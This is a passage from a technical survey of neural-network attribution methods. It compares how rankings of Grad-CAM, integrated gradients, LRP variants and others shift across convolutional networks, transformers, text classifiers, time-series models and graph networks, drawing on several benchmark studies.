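Some studies use attribution methods to compare networks. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, asked which of three networks kept the most stable attribution maps during fine-tuning on chest X-rays. They first trained only a new final layer on top of fixed ImageNet weights, then trained the whole network. After each stage, they marked the pixels in each image that scored above 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, and they divided the area shared by the two markings by the total area the markings covered. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly after both stages.

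With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 came first at 0.777, followed by DenseNet201 at 0.699 and ResNet50V2 at 0.519. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 came first at 0.690, followed by InceptionV3 at 0.643 and ResNet50V2 at 0.383. The choice of method can therefore affect which network appears more stable. The experiment ranks networks rather than methods, based on how much their maps change. It does not measure whether the maps are faithful.

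The reversal at the top of the ranking is less certain than these averages suggest. Elangovan and Ting weighted the classes by rarity, so tuberculosis accounted for 52.8% of the average although it made up 4.2% of the test images.

| Class | Weight | LayerCAM, DenseNet201 | LayerCAM, InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 0.528 | 0.617 | 0.775 | 0.615 | 0.688 |
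| Normal | 0.235 | 0.833 | 0.806 | 0.816 | 0.622 |
| COVID-19 | 0.089 | 0.825 | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.087 | 0.711 | 0.774 | 0.677 | 0.606 |
| Lung opacity | 0.062 | 0.695 | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.725 |

The order of the two networks changes between methods only for pneumonia. In each of the other four classes, the same network leads with both methods, and the overall reversal comes mainly from the size of the gaps. Without the class weights, InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, which the paper classes as negligible. DenseNet201's lead with Grad-CAM++ is clearer, at 0.127.

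The ranking depends on the measure of stability at least as much as on the method. Elangovan and Ting also calculated the ordinary correlation between the maps before and after full training. With LayerCAM, ResNet50V2 had the highest correlation (0.403) and InceptionV3 the lowest (0.220), the reverse of the order by shared area. The correlations also reversed the order with Grad-CAM++. One possible reason is that broad maps overlap a lot even when the pattern inside them changes.

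Other medical studies give mixed evidence on whether a method keeps its rank across networks. Elangovan and Ting cite a chest X-ray benchmark in which seven methods, including Grad-CAM, all located abnormalities less well than radiologists. Sigut and colleagues report that Grad-CAM did best of the seven. But only three of the methods ran on all three of the benchmark's networks, so Grad-CAM's lead over the other four was measured on only one network, a DenseNet.

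Sigut and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues in which 14 clinicians judged maps from 13 methods, all computed on InceptionV3 networks for three retinal diseases. The most suitable method for one diagnosis was not necessarily the most suitable for another, even though the architecture was the same.

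## Transformers and other attention models

Transformers contain attention and layer normalisation, which most convolutional networks lack. Attention multiplies signals together, and layer normalisation divides values by a quantity calculated from those values. Both stop Input times Gradient scores from adding up to the output.

### Layer normalisation cancels the total

Layer normalisation takes a group of values, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

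$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathbb{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and prevents division by zero. Doubling every $x_i$ doubles the top and the bottom of the fraction, so the output stays almost the same. The output therefore has no slope in the direction of the input itself, and the sum of $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ is close to zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the exact relation between the total score $R$ above the layer and the total below it:

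$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one hundred-thousandth of the total gets through.

In this example, the values are 5, 3 and 1, and the output is the first normalised value, 1.22. The table compares a backward pass that uses the true gradient with one that treats the standard deviation as a constant.

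| | First value | Second value | Third value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times Gradient | 0.51 | -0.61 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Standard deviation held constant | 2.04 | -0.61 | -0.20 | 1.22 |

The individual scores do not vanish, but they cancel. The order changes too: by size, Input times Gradient puts the second value first.

### Attention counts some effects more than once

An attention head computes each output as a weighted average of its inputs, $y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\,x_i$. The weights $p_{ij}$ come from a softmax over match scores $q_{ij}$, which also depend on the inputs. An input can therefore affect the output both by being averaged and by changing the weights.

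Suppose a query word collects information from words A and B, and each word is represented by a single number: 0.55 for the query, 2 for A and 0 for B. Each match score is the query's number times the word's number, which gives 1.1 for A and 0 for B. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output, the weighted sum of A and B, is 1.5. Input times Gradient gives A a score of 1.91, because raising A also raises its weight, and gives the query 0.41. The total is 2.32, well above the output.

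Ali and colleagues derived the general relation, under a simplifying assumption that the inputs and match scores are centred on zero:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)^{T}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

Here $x'$ stands for the query inputs, and the covariance measures how strongly high match scores go with high values across the words. In the example, the covariance is 0.41 and the excess is twice that, or 0.82. Some heads can therefore get too much credit and others too little.

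Integrated gradients avoids this problem because it satisfies completeness. With a zero baseline it gives A 1.34 and the query 0.16.

### Holding the weights constant

Ali and colleagues preserve the total attribution through attention and layer normalization by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants during the backward pass. Both layers then behave like linear layers, and running ordinary Input times Gradient gives a form of LRP. The change takes one extra call in the code for each layer.

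They tested this mainly on text classifiers, starting from an empty input and adding the highest-scoring parts first. The table gives the area under the curve of the correct class's probability as parts are added, where higher is better. Attention rollout, included for comparison, multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and uses no gradient.

| Method | IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | Emotions in tweets | MNIST digits |
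|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.516 | 0.324 |
| Attention rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 | 0.358 |
| Input times Gradient | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.942 |
| Standard deviation constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.947 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.948 |

Most of the improvement came from layer normalisation. Fixing attention alone helped on some datasets and slightly hurt on IMDB.

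Scores with the wrong total can still rank the parts of an input well. On the digits network, which treats an image as a graph of patches, the sum of the Input times Gradient scores was almost anticorrelated with the output, yet the method scored 0.942, against 0.948 for the corrected version. The correction is needed to measure how much of the output each part supplied, but it may add little for a user who only wants to find the most important parts.

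### AttnLRP and MambaLRP

Holding the attention weights constant has a cost. The query gets a score of zero, so the map cannot show why the head attended to A rather than B. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, pass part of the score through the softmax instead. Their rule for a match score $q_i$ with attention weight $s_i$ is

$$R(q_i) = q_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i\sum_k R(s_k)\Big)$$

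The rule comes from a linear approximation of softmax at the actual input. Softmax has no explicit bias term, but when all $N$ inputs are zero, each output is $1/N$. Achtibat and colleagues treat this as a hidden bias and assign part of the score to it. They report that most earlier rules, which assigned the whole score to the inputs, could become numerically unstable.

Where attention multiplies the weights by the values, AttnLRP gives half of the score to each. In the example, 0.75 goes to A's value and 0.75 to its attention weight. Of the attention weight's 0.75, the softmax rule passes on 0.21, split equally between A and the query, and the hidden bias absorbs the remaining 0.54.

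| Method | Word A | Word B | Query | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times Gradient | 1.91 | 0 | 0.41 | |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.34 | 0 | 0.16 | |
| Attention weights constant | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | |
| AttnLRP | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The attributions from every method except Input times Gradient sum to the output of 1.5, apart from rounding. These methods divide the output differently, so the total alone is not enough to choose between them.

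The scores from equal splitting also depend on how the network groups its multiplications. If a network computes $abc$ as $(ab)c$, then $c$ receives half of the score and $a$ and $b$ receive a quarter each. If it computes $a(bc)$, then $a$ receives half. Both networks compute the same function, so the rule lacks implementation invariance.

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) adapts LRP to Mamba, a network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running internal state. Mamba also multiplies signals, because the current input controls what it writes to the state and reads from it. A gate, for example, multiplies two signals. If they are 3 and 2, the output is 6, but Input times Gradient gives each signal 6, a total of 12. MambaLRP halves these scores, so each signal gets 3. It treats the input-dependent settings of the state as constants, as Ali and colleagues do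 with attention weights, and does the same with the sigmoid factor in the swish activation, $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$. At $x = 2$, the input times the slope is then 1.76, which equals the output of swish, instead of 2.18.

### Why each kind of layer needs its own rule

LRP works one layer at a time, so a single layer without a suitable rule can distort every score below it. Many different rules can preserve the total relevance, so the user has to choose a suitable one for each layer. The plain gradient requires no such choice, because each operation has only one derivative and software already contains it.

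Researchers have repeatedly found parts of the transformer that earlier LRP rules left out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of LRP for transformers handled the attention blocks but not the ordinary neurons between them. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing versions also ignored positional encoding, which represents the position of each piece of the input, so the relevance scores again failed to add up to the model's output.

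Even a complete set of rules may need different settings for different transformers. Achtibat and colleagues saw strong noise in the maps of vision transformers but none in those of language models. They therefore use the gamma rule, which gives more weight to positive contributions, in the linear layers of vision transformers only.

Two recent papers reduce the programming work. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes its scores as Input times Gradient in one backward pass, using modified local rules for attention, normalisation and activation functions. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches the rules to the elementary operations that the software records during the forward pass, rather than to whole layers, so a new architecture built from familiar operations should need no new rules. Someone still has to choose a rule for each operation.

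### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested whether rankings from a convolutional network hold on transformers. They applied 13 methods to eight pretrained networks, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs each time and explaining the predicted class. The networks were:

- ResNet-50, the only conventional convolutional network
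- ViT-B/16, where every image patch attends to every other
- Swin-B, where patches attend only within small windows
- PVT-v2, which shortens the list of patches to attend to
- MaxViT-S, which alternates between local blocks and a sparse grid over the whole image
- MobileViT-v2, a mixture of convolution and attention
- EfficientViT-B1 and B2, which replace softmax attention with a cheaper linear form

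AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, because its published software has no specific rules for the attention in the other six transformers. The LRP implementation in Captum, a standard library, ran on none of them.

The main localisation test was the Pointing Game, with a box around each object as the target. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, and random points scored about 0.61.

| Network | Plain gradient | Input times Gradient | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
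|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Swin-B | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

On ResNet-50, integrated gradients clearly beat Input times Gradient, which beat the plain gradient. On ViT-B/16, all three scored barely above chance and within 0.01 of each other, too close to rank. AttnLRP scored 0.83 on ViT-B/16, well above these three but slightly below SmoothGrad.

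Nishankar and colleagues took the 11 methods that ran on every network, ranked them separately for each network, and calculated the rank correlation for each pair of networks. The average was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Unrelated rankings would average 0, so the rankings agreed weakly. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

Grad-CAM and the related Grad-CAM++ cause much of this disagreement. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores without them raises the average from 0.35 to about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 from 0.17 to 0.87. The other nine methods rank in nearly the same order on those two networks. This fits the LATEC results of Klein and colleagues, where Grad-CAM and its relatives changed rank more than most methods between convolutional networks and transformers.

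Across the eight networks, SmoothGrad had the best average rank in the Pointing Game and was significantly ahead of the plain gradient and Input times Gradient. With only eight networks, the statistical test could not distinguish methods whose average ranks differed by less than 5.34 places out of 11.

### Grad-CAM on linear attention

Grad-CAM's score fell from 0.98 on ResNet-50 to 0.70 and 0.55 on the two EfficientViT networks. EfficientViT ends in a 7-by-7 grid of features, as Swin does, so missing positions did not cause the drop. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention lets information from the whole image reach every grid position, so each position no longer corresponds to one part of the image. In 20 images, the strength of the final features varied much less across the grid in EfficientViT (coefficient of variation 0.29) than in Swin (0.56).

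This explanation is incomplete, because attention in ViT-B/16 also connects every position to every other, yet Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on that model. The flatter features may matter more than the global connections, but the experiments did not vary the two separately.

### Why Grad-CAM++ is unstable

Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions, while Grad-CAM++ gives each position its own weight. This weight is a fraction with the second derivative in the numerator and a mixture of second and third derivatives in the denominator. Nishankar and colleagues argue that global attention can make the terms in the denominator cancel. The denominator is then close to zero, so tiny changes in the image produce huge changes in the map.

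One test of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ added small disturbances to 100 images and measured the largest change in each map. On Swin-B, the median was 0.18 for both methods. On ViT-B/16, it was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, which reached 523 on its worst image. On MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ produced constant, useless maps for 78 of the 100 images.

A simpler version of the same argument may be enough. Common Grad-CAM++ code does not compute second and third derivatives, but uses the square and cube of the first derivative $g$. If $S$ is the sum of a feature map's values, the weight then reduces to

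$$\frac{1}{2 + gS}$$

The method uses only positive gradients, and the sum $S$ cannot be negative after a ReLU, so the denominator is at least 2. Transformer features can be negative, which can bring the denominator close to zero. For example, with $g = 0.1$ and $S = -19.9$, the denominator is 0.01 and the weight is 100. If the benchmark's code used this shortcut, negative features could cause the instability without any cancellation between the derivatives at different positions.

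Grad-CAM's stability varied with its implementation. On ViT-B/16, its average sensitivity was 1.94 in the main experiment and 0.27 in the repeat, which used different code and measured at a different point in the network. ViT-B/16 predicts from a class token, so the patches in the final layer receive no gradient and the user has to choose an earlier point.

### Boxes and pixel-accurate masks

Eight of 11 methods scored 0.92 or more on the Pointing Game with ResNet-50, close to the maximum, because a compact blob near the middle of the picture almost always peaks inside a large central box.

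Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured, for six methods, what share of each map's total score lay inside the exact outline of the object. For a uniform map, this share would be 0.18. The methods included VarGrad, which uses the variance of the gradients across noisy copies of the input, whereas SmoothGrad uses their mean.

| Network | Grad-CAM, box | VarGrad, box | Grad-CAM, outline | VarGrad, outline |
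|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM's perfect scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.60. VarGrad equalled or beat it on five of the eight networks, but Grad-CAM stayed clearly ahead on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. Part of the drop comes from Grad-CAM's 7-by-7 grid on most of these networks, because each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and is too coarse to follow an outline. Grad-CAM failed both this test and the box test on linear attention.

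### A faithfulness test that separated nothing

The benchmark's main faithfulness test, faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of pixels and correlates the sum of their scores with the drop in output. The average correlations ranged from -0.072 to 0.085, and a test for consistent differences between methods gave $p = 0.57$. Each set contained 224 of the image's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent, so the output probably changed too little to measure. The benchmark also used 20 sets per image instead of the library's usual 100.

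The statistical test detects methods that do well on all the networks. It would find none if the scores were pure noise or if the true order of the methods differed from network to network. With 1,000 images, the sampling error of each average is only about 0.007, so some of the differences are probably real even though no method led consistently. The result of a second faithfulness test, which removed pixels in order, was close to significant after correction for multiple tests ($p = 0.055$).

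The benchmark also replaced every attribution score with its absolute value. Hesse and colleagues found that this roughly halved the single-deletion score of integrated gradients on ResNet-50, so the benchmark may have put that method at a disadvantage.

Nishankar and colleagues used one random seed. Their networks ranged from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of size. The networks were public checkpoints, so differences in training may also matter. Grad-CAM scored 0.15 higher on the smaller of the two EfficientViT networks, even though they share a design.

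### ViT-Base and CLIP

Kowsar and colleagues compared 11 explanation methods on ResNet-50, ViT-Base and CLIP, using ImageNet and ten medical image datasets. Across all the datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on ViT-Base, where Grad-CAM ranked first. Occlusion ranked first on CLIP, whose image encoder has nearly the same architecture as ViT-Base but was trained on captions instead of class labels.

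The medical results are of little use for comparing architectures, because the benchmark used MedViT networks there instead of ViT-Base. The ImageNet results allow a closer comparison. The table gives average ranks (lower is better) over six tests from the detailed results. IG-IDGI and Guided Integrated Gradients are variants of integrated gradients.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
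| Grad-CAM | 4.50 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.67 | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.50 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 6.33 | 4.33 | 7.83 |
| IG-IDGI | 5.33 | 6.00 | 3.33 |
| Occlusion | 5.33 | 7.17 | 6.83 |
| Plain gradient | 9.50 | 8.33 | 7.67 |

There is no sign that the method rankings on the two transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP, agree better with each other than with the ranking on ResNet-50, a convolutional network. IG-IDGI came first on CLIP but tied for sixth on ViT-Base, and Guided Integrated Gradients came third on ViT-Base but ninth on CLIP. Without guided backpropagation, which probably returned the plain gradient on both transformers, the rank correlation between ViT-Base and CLIP is about 0.56. ResNet-50 has a correlation of 0.71 with ViT-Base and 0.70 with CLIP. With ten methods, these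 differences could be due to chance.

Kowsar and colleagues attribute the difference between ViT-Base and CLIP to the training objective, but their experiment does not isolate the objective's effect. The two networks were trained on different images, and their patch sizes may also have differed. The paper says both use 32-pixel patches, but its supplement lists a ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches. The researchers also removed CLIP's text encoder, which normally supplies the class descriptions, so the output they explained may not be equivalent to a class logit.

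The combined ranks have problems of their own:

- Two of the six tests have identical results in every row, so one measurement counts twice.
- The paper's summary table puts SmoothGrad first on CLIP for ImageNet, with an average rank of 2.83, while the detailed table gives it 5.50.
- On two medical datasets, ResNet-50 assigned nearly every image to the same class, and every method scored exactly 0.500 on the doubled test.

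These problems also weaken the guide for choosing a method that Kowsar and colleagues based on the rankings.

### Where the comparisons agree and differ

In both benchmarks, Grad-CAM scores well on a standard vision transformer and the plain gradient scores poorly on ImageNet. The results differ on whether SmoothGrad is more stable than integrated gradients. Nishankar and colleagues found that SmoothGrad changed much less when they disturbed the image slightly (0.242 against 0.887 on ResNet-50, and 0.699 against 1.110 on ViT-B/16). Kowsar and colleagues found the opposite (0.773 against 0.350 on ResNet-50, and 0.897 against 0.256 on ViT-Base). The networks are similar or the same, so the settings of the method or the test must account for most of the reversal.

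A third comparison contradicts the other two on Grad-CAM. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to produce attribution maps and compared it with eight existing methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM ranked last of the eight, with a score of 0.212 (insertion minus deletion), while integrated gradients scored 0.369. In Kowsar and colleagues' results for ViT-Base, Grad-CAM beat integrated gradients on both insertion (0.525 to 0.404) and deletion (0.138 to 0.143, where lower is better).

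The choice of images and fill values explains part of this. Schinagl and colleagues repeated the test on 5,000 images that the network classified with high confidence, using a blurred background for insertion and black for deletion. Grad-CAM then scored 0.496 and integrated gradients 0.518. This reduced the gap between them from 0.156 to 0.022 on the same network. The layer at which each study applied Grad-CAM may also explain some of the difference.

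Schinagl and colleagues also tested ViT-B/32, which has the same layout but cuts the image into larger patches. The score for integrated gradients hardly changed (0.369 and 0.365), but the method rose from seventh to fourth of the eight because three methods designed for transformers did worse with large patches. The top three methods and the last one kept their places. The rank correlation between the two networks was 0.76, which is only moderate agreement by the threshold that Duan and colleagues used for convolutional networks.

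## Text, time series, graphs and language models

Most of the evidence that rankings of explanation methods change with the network comes from photographs, where nobody knows for certain which pixels a network used. With text, time series and molecules, researchers can sometimes design tasks where they know in advance which parts of the input must matter. The main studies date from 2020 to 2023 and use networks that are small by current standards.

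### Three text classifiers and a masking test

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared a convolutional network, an LSTM (a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and keeps a memory of it) and BERT (an early transformer). They trained five copies of each network, from different random seeds, on each of three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, judging the sentiment of film reviews, and judging the sentiment of tweets.

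A network represents each word by a list of numbers, often several hundred, called an embedding. A gradient method gives each number a score, and the user has to combine these into one score per word. Atanasova and colleagues tried the mean and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The choice matters because positive and negative scores cancel in a mean. A word with scores of 2 and -2 has a mean of 0 but an L2 norm of about 2.8.

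The evaluation approximated ground truth by masking the highest-scoring words in steps of 10% and measuring how far performance fell. The table gives the area under the performance curve for the sentence-pair task, and a lower area is better. Masking words in random order gave an area of 56.1.

| Method | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times Gradient, L2 norm | 31.6 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
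| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 34.2 | 38.3 | 38.0 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 34.2 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 34.3 | 38.3 | 38.0 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 47.7 | 44.5 | 53.4 |
| Input times Gradient, mean | 47.1 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| Shapley value sampling | 51.8 | 51.1 | 56.1 |
| Occlusion | 54.3 | 54.7 | 55.2 |
| LIME | 56.2 | 51.9 | 48.1 |

The methods in the top four rows also took the first four places on the other two tasks, for all three networks. This is good evidence that the ranking is stable, particularly because each score averages five training runs. The order of the lower rows changed more. LIME came last on the convolutional network but fifth on BERT, while Input times Gradient with the mean fell from fifth to last. The rank correlations calculated from these scores are 0.96 between the convolutional network and the LSTM, 0.74 between the LSTM and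 BERT, and 0.66 between the convolutional network and BERT.

Some of the stability is less impressive than it looks, because the top four rows may represent only two distinct methods. BERT and the LSTM normally contain no ReLUs for guided backpropagation to alter, so its L2 scores should match the plain gradient's, and they nearly do. The scores also match for the convolutional network, which does use ReLU, so the guided rule may not have taken effect there. The plain gradient did equally well with the mean as with L2, probably because the code took absolute values first. On the film reviews, the best scores for BERT and the convolutional network were about 49.0, hardly better than the 49.3 of a random order.

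Atanasova and colleagues also compared the maps with words that people had marked as justifying the label. For tweets, the plain gradient matched these words better than Input times Gradient did on the convolutional network (0.815 against 0.774, both with the L2 norm), but worse on BERT (0.725 against 0.774). However, matching people's choices is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

### Shortcuts planted in text

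Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made the networks use particular words. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data, inserted them into copies of real texts and let the tokens determine the label. These synthetic examples increased each dataset by 20%. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- Single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1.
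- Token in context: the same tokens count only if a further special token is present.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues then checked that the network had learned the rule. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, networks trained on data with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate. Networks trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, the same as guessing, so the rest of the text did not predict the label. A good map should therefore rank the planted tokens first.

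The datasets were short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The table gives the share of planted tokens among the top-ranked tokens, averaged over the three datasets. It counts one top token for the single-token shortcut and two for the others. Input times Gradient and integrated gradients here sum the signed scores within each word, which gives the same ranking as averaging them.

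| Method | Network | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | LSTM | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | BERT | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Input times Gradient | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Input times Gradient | BERT | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | BERT | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
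| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | BERT | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | BERT | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

On the LSTM, Input times Gradient is better on average than the plain gradient for every kind of shortcut, but on BERT the plain gradient is better by a wide margin. A developer who chose between them based on the LSTM results and then moved to BERT would miss more than half of the planted tokens.

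Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. This could explain why the plain gradient improves but not why Input times Gradient gets worse. Layer normalisation is a likely cause of that decline, because it makes Input times Gradient scores cancel. It could also explain why, on BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same scores as Input times Gradient on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, whether it used 100 steps or 1,000.

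BERT normalises the embeddings before its first attention layer. If the path from zero scales the whole embedding, including the part that encodes the word's position, then multiplying it by $\alpha$ leaves the output almost unchanged:

$$F(\alpha x) = F(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla F(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla F(x)$$

Every gradient along the path is then a multiple of the gradient at the input, so averaging them changes the size of the scores but not their order. The output changes only in a tiny stretch next to zero, which even 1,000 steps miss. Checking whether the scores add up to the change in output would therefore reveal the problem. A baseline made of mask tokens avoids the problem because the path no longer just rescales the input.

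The results for the LSTM conflict with those of Atanasova and colleagues, where the plain gradient beat the signed version of Input times Gradient on all three networks. Atanasova and colleagues measured whether masking words lowers performance on ordinary text, while the other study measured whether a map finds a few decisive tokens. In both studies, the signed version did badly on BERT. But in later experiments by Ali and colleagues, Input times Gradient did far better than a random order on transformers that classify film reviews, so this result does not hold for every test.

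Bastings and colleagues trained one network for each combination and ran each experiment once. The order of the two methods reverses in seven of the nine combinations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Both exceptions are on long film reviews. There, on the LSTM, the two methods tied on the single-token shortcut, and the plain gradient did better on the token in context. Smaller differences in the table may disappear if the networks are retrained.

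### Why planted shortcuts are stronger evidence than deletion

A deletion test damages the input to score a map, so the output may fall because of the damage itself. A test with a planted shortcut leaves the text intact and checks only where the map ranks the planted tokens. The correct answer doesn't depend on a fill value or the network's confidence, and it is the same for every method and network, so scores for an LSTM and a transformer are easier to compare.

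The accuracy check shows that the network needs the planted tokens, but not that other tokens have no effect. The word "terrible" may change the logit even when the shortcut determines the label. Bastings and colleagues partly addressed this by planting shortcuts that contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar. When two tokens determine the label together, the test also does not establish how to divide the credit between them.

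Planted tokens are also unusually easy to find because they are rare, unambiguous and decisive, whereas the evidence in an ordinary review is spread over many partly redundant words. Input times Gradient found every single-token shortcut on the LSTM but only 35% of the tokens in the context shortcut on long reviews. Success on a simple shortcut does not guarantee success on a slightly harder one, let alone on a network's normal reasoning. The test also uses a network retrained on altered data, so it helps in choosing a method but can't show that a map of the original network is correct.

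### Time series

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) used artificial signals with 50 features measured at 50 time steps. They added a constant to a chosen block of values for one class and subtracted it for the other, so they knew which values distinguished the classes. They combined ten designs with seven kinds of background signal to make 70 datasets. The networks were an LSTM, an LSTM with attention to earlier inputs, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides filters along the time axis. All the networks in the reported results were more than 95% accurate.

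Ismail and colleagues found that the choice of network had the largest effect on how well the maps matched the informative block, and they found no clear difference between the ten attribution methods. On the LSTM, masking a method's highest-ranked values lowered accuracy about as much as masking random ones. The maps usually highlighted the right moments but marked nearly every feature at those moments.

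The TCN results also show that a deletion test can disagree with the known answer. In the table, "match" combines precision (how much of the map falls on informative values) and recall (how much of the information it captures), and higher is better. "Accuracy" is the area under the accuracy curve as the highest-ranked values are removed, and lower is better. DeepSHAP is a version of DeepLIFT that averages over several reference inputs.

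| Method on the TCN | Match, fixed block | Accuracy, fixed block | Match, moving block | Accuracy, moving block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.331 | 64.90 | 0.225 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.294 | 64.00 | 0.241 | 92.90 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.344 | 68.30 | 0.288 | 94.05 |
| Plain gradient with rescaling | 0.399 | 62.20 | 0.335 | 84.00 |

For the fixed block, DeepSHAP matched the informative values best of the three standard methods and SmoothGrad worst, but the deletion test ranked them in the opposite order. Unnatural inputs cannot explain the reversal, because Ismail and colleagues replaced the masked values with new draws from the same background signal. A more likely reason is that the block is redundant and the network needs only part of it, so a map of the values it used can differ from a map of all the informative values. A known signal in the data is therefore a weaker test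 of an explanation method than a planted shortcut that the network must use.

The last row uses temporal saliency rescaling, a correction proposed by Ismail and colleagues. It masks each moment in turn and records how much the whole map changes, does the same for each feature at the important moments, and multiplies the two results. This improved the maps on several architectures, though not for SmoothGrad, and it requires many more gradient calculations. When they treated the same data as an image and trained an ordinary convolutional network on it, the plain gradient separated informative values from the rest. The failure therefore depended on how the network handled time as well as on the explanation method.

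### Graphs

Molecules are natural graphs, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, trained networks to detect substructures such as a benzene ring, so the correct map marks the atoms of that substructure. In each of their four kinds of network, atoms repeatedly update their values using information from their neighbours:

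- A graph convolutional network (GCN) uses only the values of the atoms.
- A message-passing network (MPNN) also uses the bonds.
- A graph attention network (GAT) weights the neighbours by attention.
- Graph Nets adds a set of values shared by the whole molecule.

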